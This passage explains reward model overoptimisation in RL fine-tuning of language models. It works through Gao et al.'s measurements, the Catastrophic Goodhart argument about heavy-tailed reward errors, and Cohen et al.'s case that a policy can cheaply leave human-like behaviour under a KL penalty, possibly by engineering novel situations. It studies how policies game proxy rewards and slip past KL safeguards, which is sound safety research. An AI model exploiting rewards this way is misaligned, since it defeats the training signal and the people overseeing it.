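Risk comes from reward hacking as well as from the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of reward hacking's effect. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the larger one's score.

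The score used in training kept rising, while the "true" score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the true score under RL by

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta'\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.3$, for example, the gain is about 2.1 at a divergence of 10, 3.1 at 100 and 2.0 at 400. At 900 it is negative, so the policy is worse than when it started. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

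Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty raised the training score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true score, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. RL also diverged much further from the reference than best-of-n sampling did, so no single KL value marks the limit of safe optimisation for every method.

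Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later observed the same rise and fall even in direct preference optimization and similar methods, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found the penalty more useful. A small KL penalty combined with cautious scoring by several reward models prevented the decline without reducing performance. The sigmoid rewards described in the previous section address the same problem by limiting how much a very high score can add to the reward.

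### Rare errors with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while its outputs are on average no better than the reference's.

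Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, and the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above a million then occur in one output in a trillion. Let the new policy produce such outputs once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference. Its KL divergence is about

$$10^{-4}\times\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}} - 10^{-4} \approx 0.0017.$$

Errors above a million average two million in this distribution, so the average proxy reward rises by about 200, while true quality doesn't change. Almost no realistic penalty would rule out this policy, since $\beta$ would have to exceed 100,000 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

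With normally distributed errors, the same trick raises the average reward by only 0.0007, because the top trillionth of a standard normal distribution starts at about 7. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed like this and independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

The tail of the reward distribution matters because the optimal policy's normalising constant is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. With heavy-tailed rewards, this average is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

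Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. A check that returns 0 or 1 can't produce huge rewards. RL would also be unlikely to find a one-in-a-trillion output by sampling. The danger is greater if future training uses rewards with no upper limit, such as money earned, especially if the model can work out which outputs get extreme rewards instead of finding them by chance.

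### When the reference only imitates people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) question whether the reference can be trusted even when it learned from trustworthy people. A language model predicts what people would write, and in an unfamiliar situation it has to assign some probability to many possibilities, including some that those people would never choose.

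Suppose an ideal predictor gives a weight of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that people in some new situation would always take action X. The predictor must then assign a probability of at least 1/1,000 to any sequence consisting only of X, however long. A policy that always chooses X therefore has a KL divergence of at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the predictor, however many times it acts. Most of this divergence comes from the first few choices, because the predictor assigns X a high probability after a run of Xs. If the people would never choose X, the policy's divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

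An agent can incur a small fixed penalty for abandoning human-like behaviour, then follow a simple, highly rewarded plan and collect rewards until the episode ends. This is easier in new situations, where no human data rules the plan out, and a capable agent might create such a situation itself.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem could matter in practice. Real language models only approximate the ideal predictor in the proof. The penalty for diverging can also outweigh the reward. If the total reward for an episode is at most 1, the penalty for a divergence of 6.9 exceeds any possible gain when $\beta$ is above about 0.14. That protects short tasks with bounded rewards and a fairly strong penalty, but many current recipes use far weaker penalties or none, and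 the protection shrinks as total rewards grow with task length.

One proposed solution is to replace the reference with a more cautious predictor. It gives each action only the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people assigns to it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If one plausible hypothesis implies that people would never choose an action, the predictor gives that action zero probability, and a policy with a finite KL budget can't take it. However, the system would have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations, and the proposal is still theoretical.
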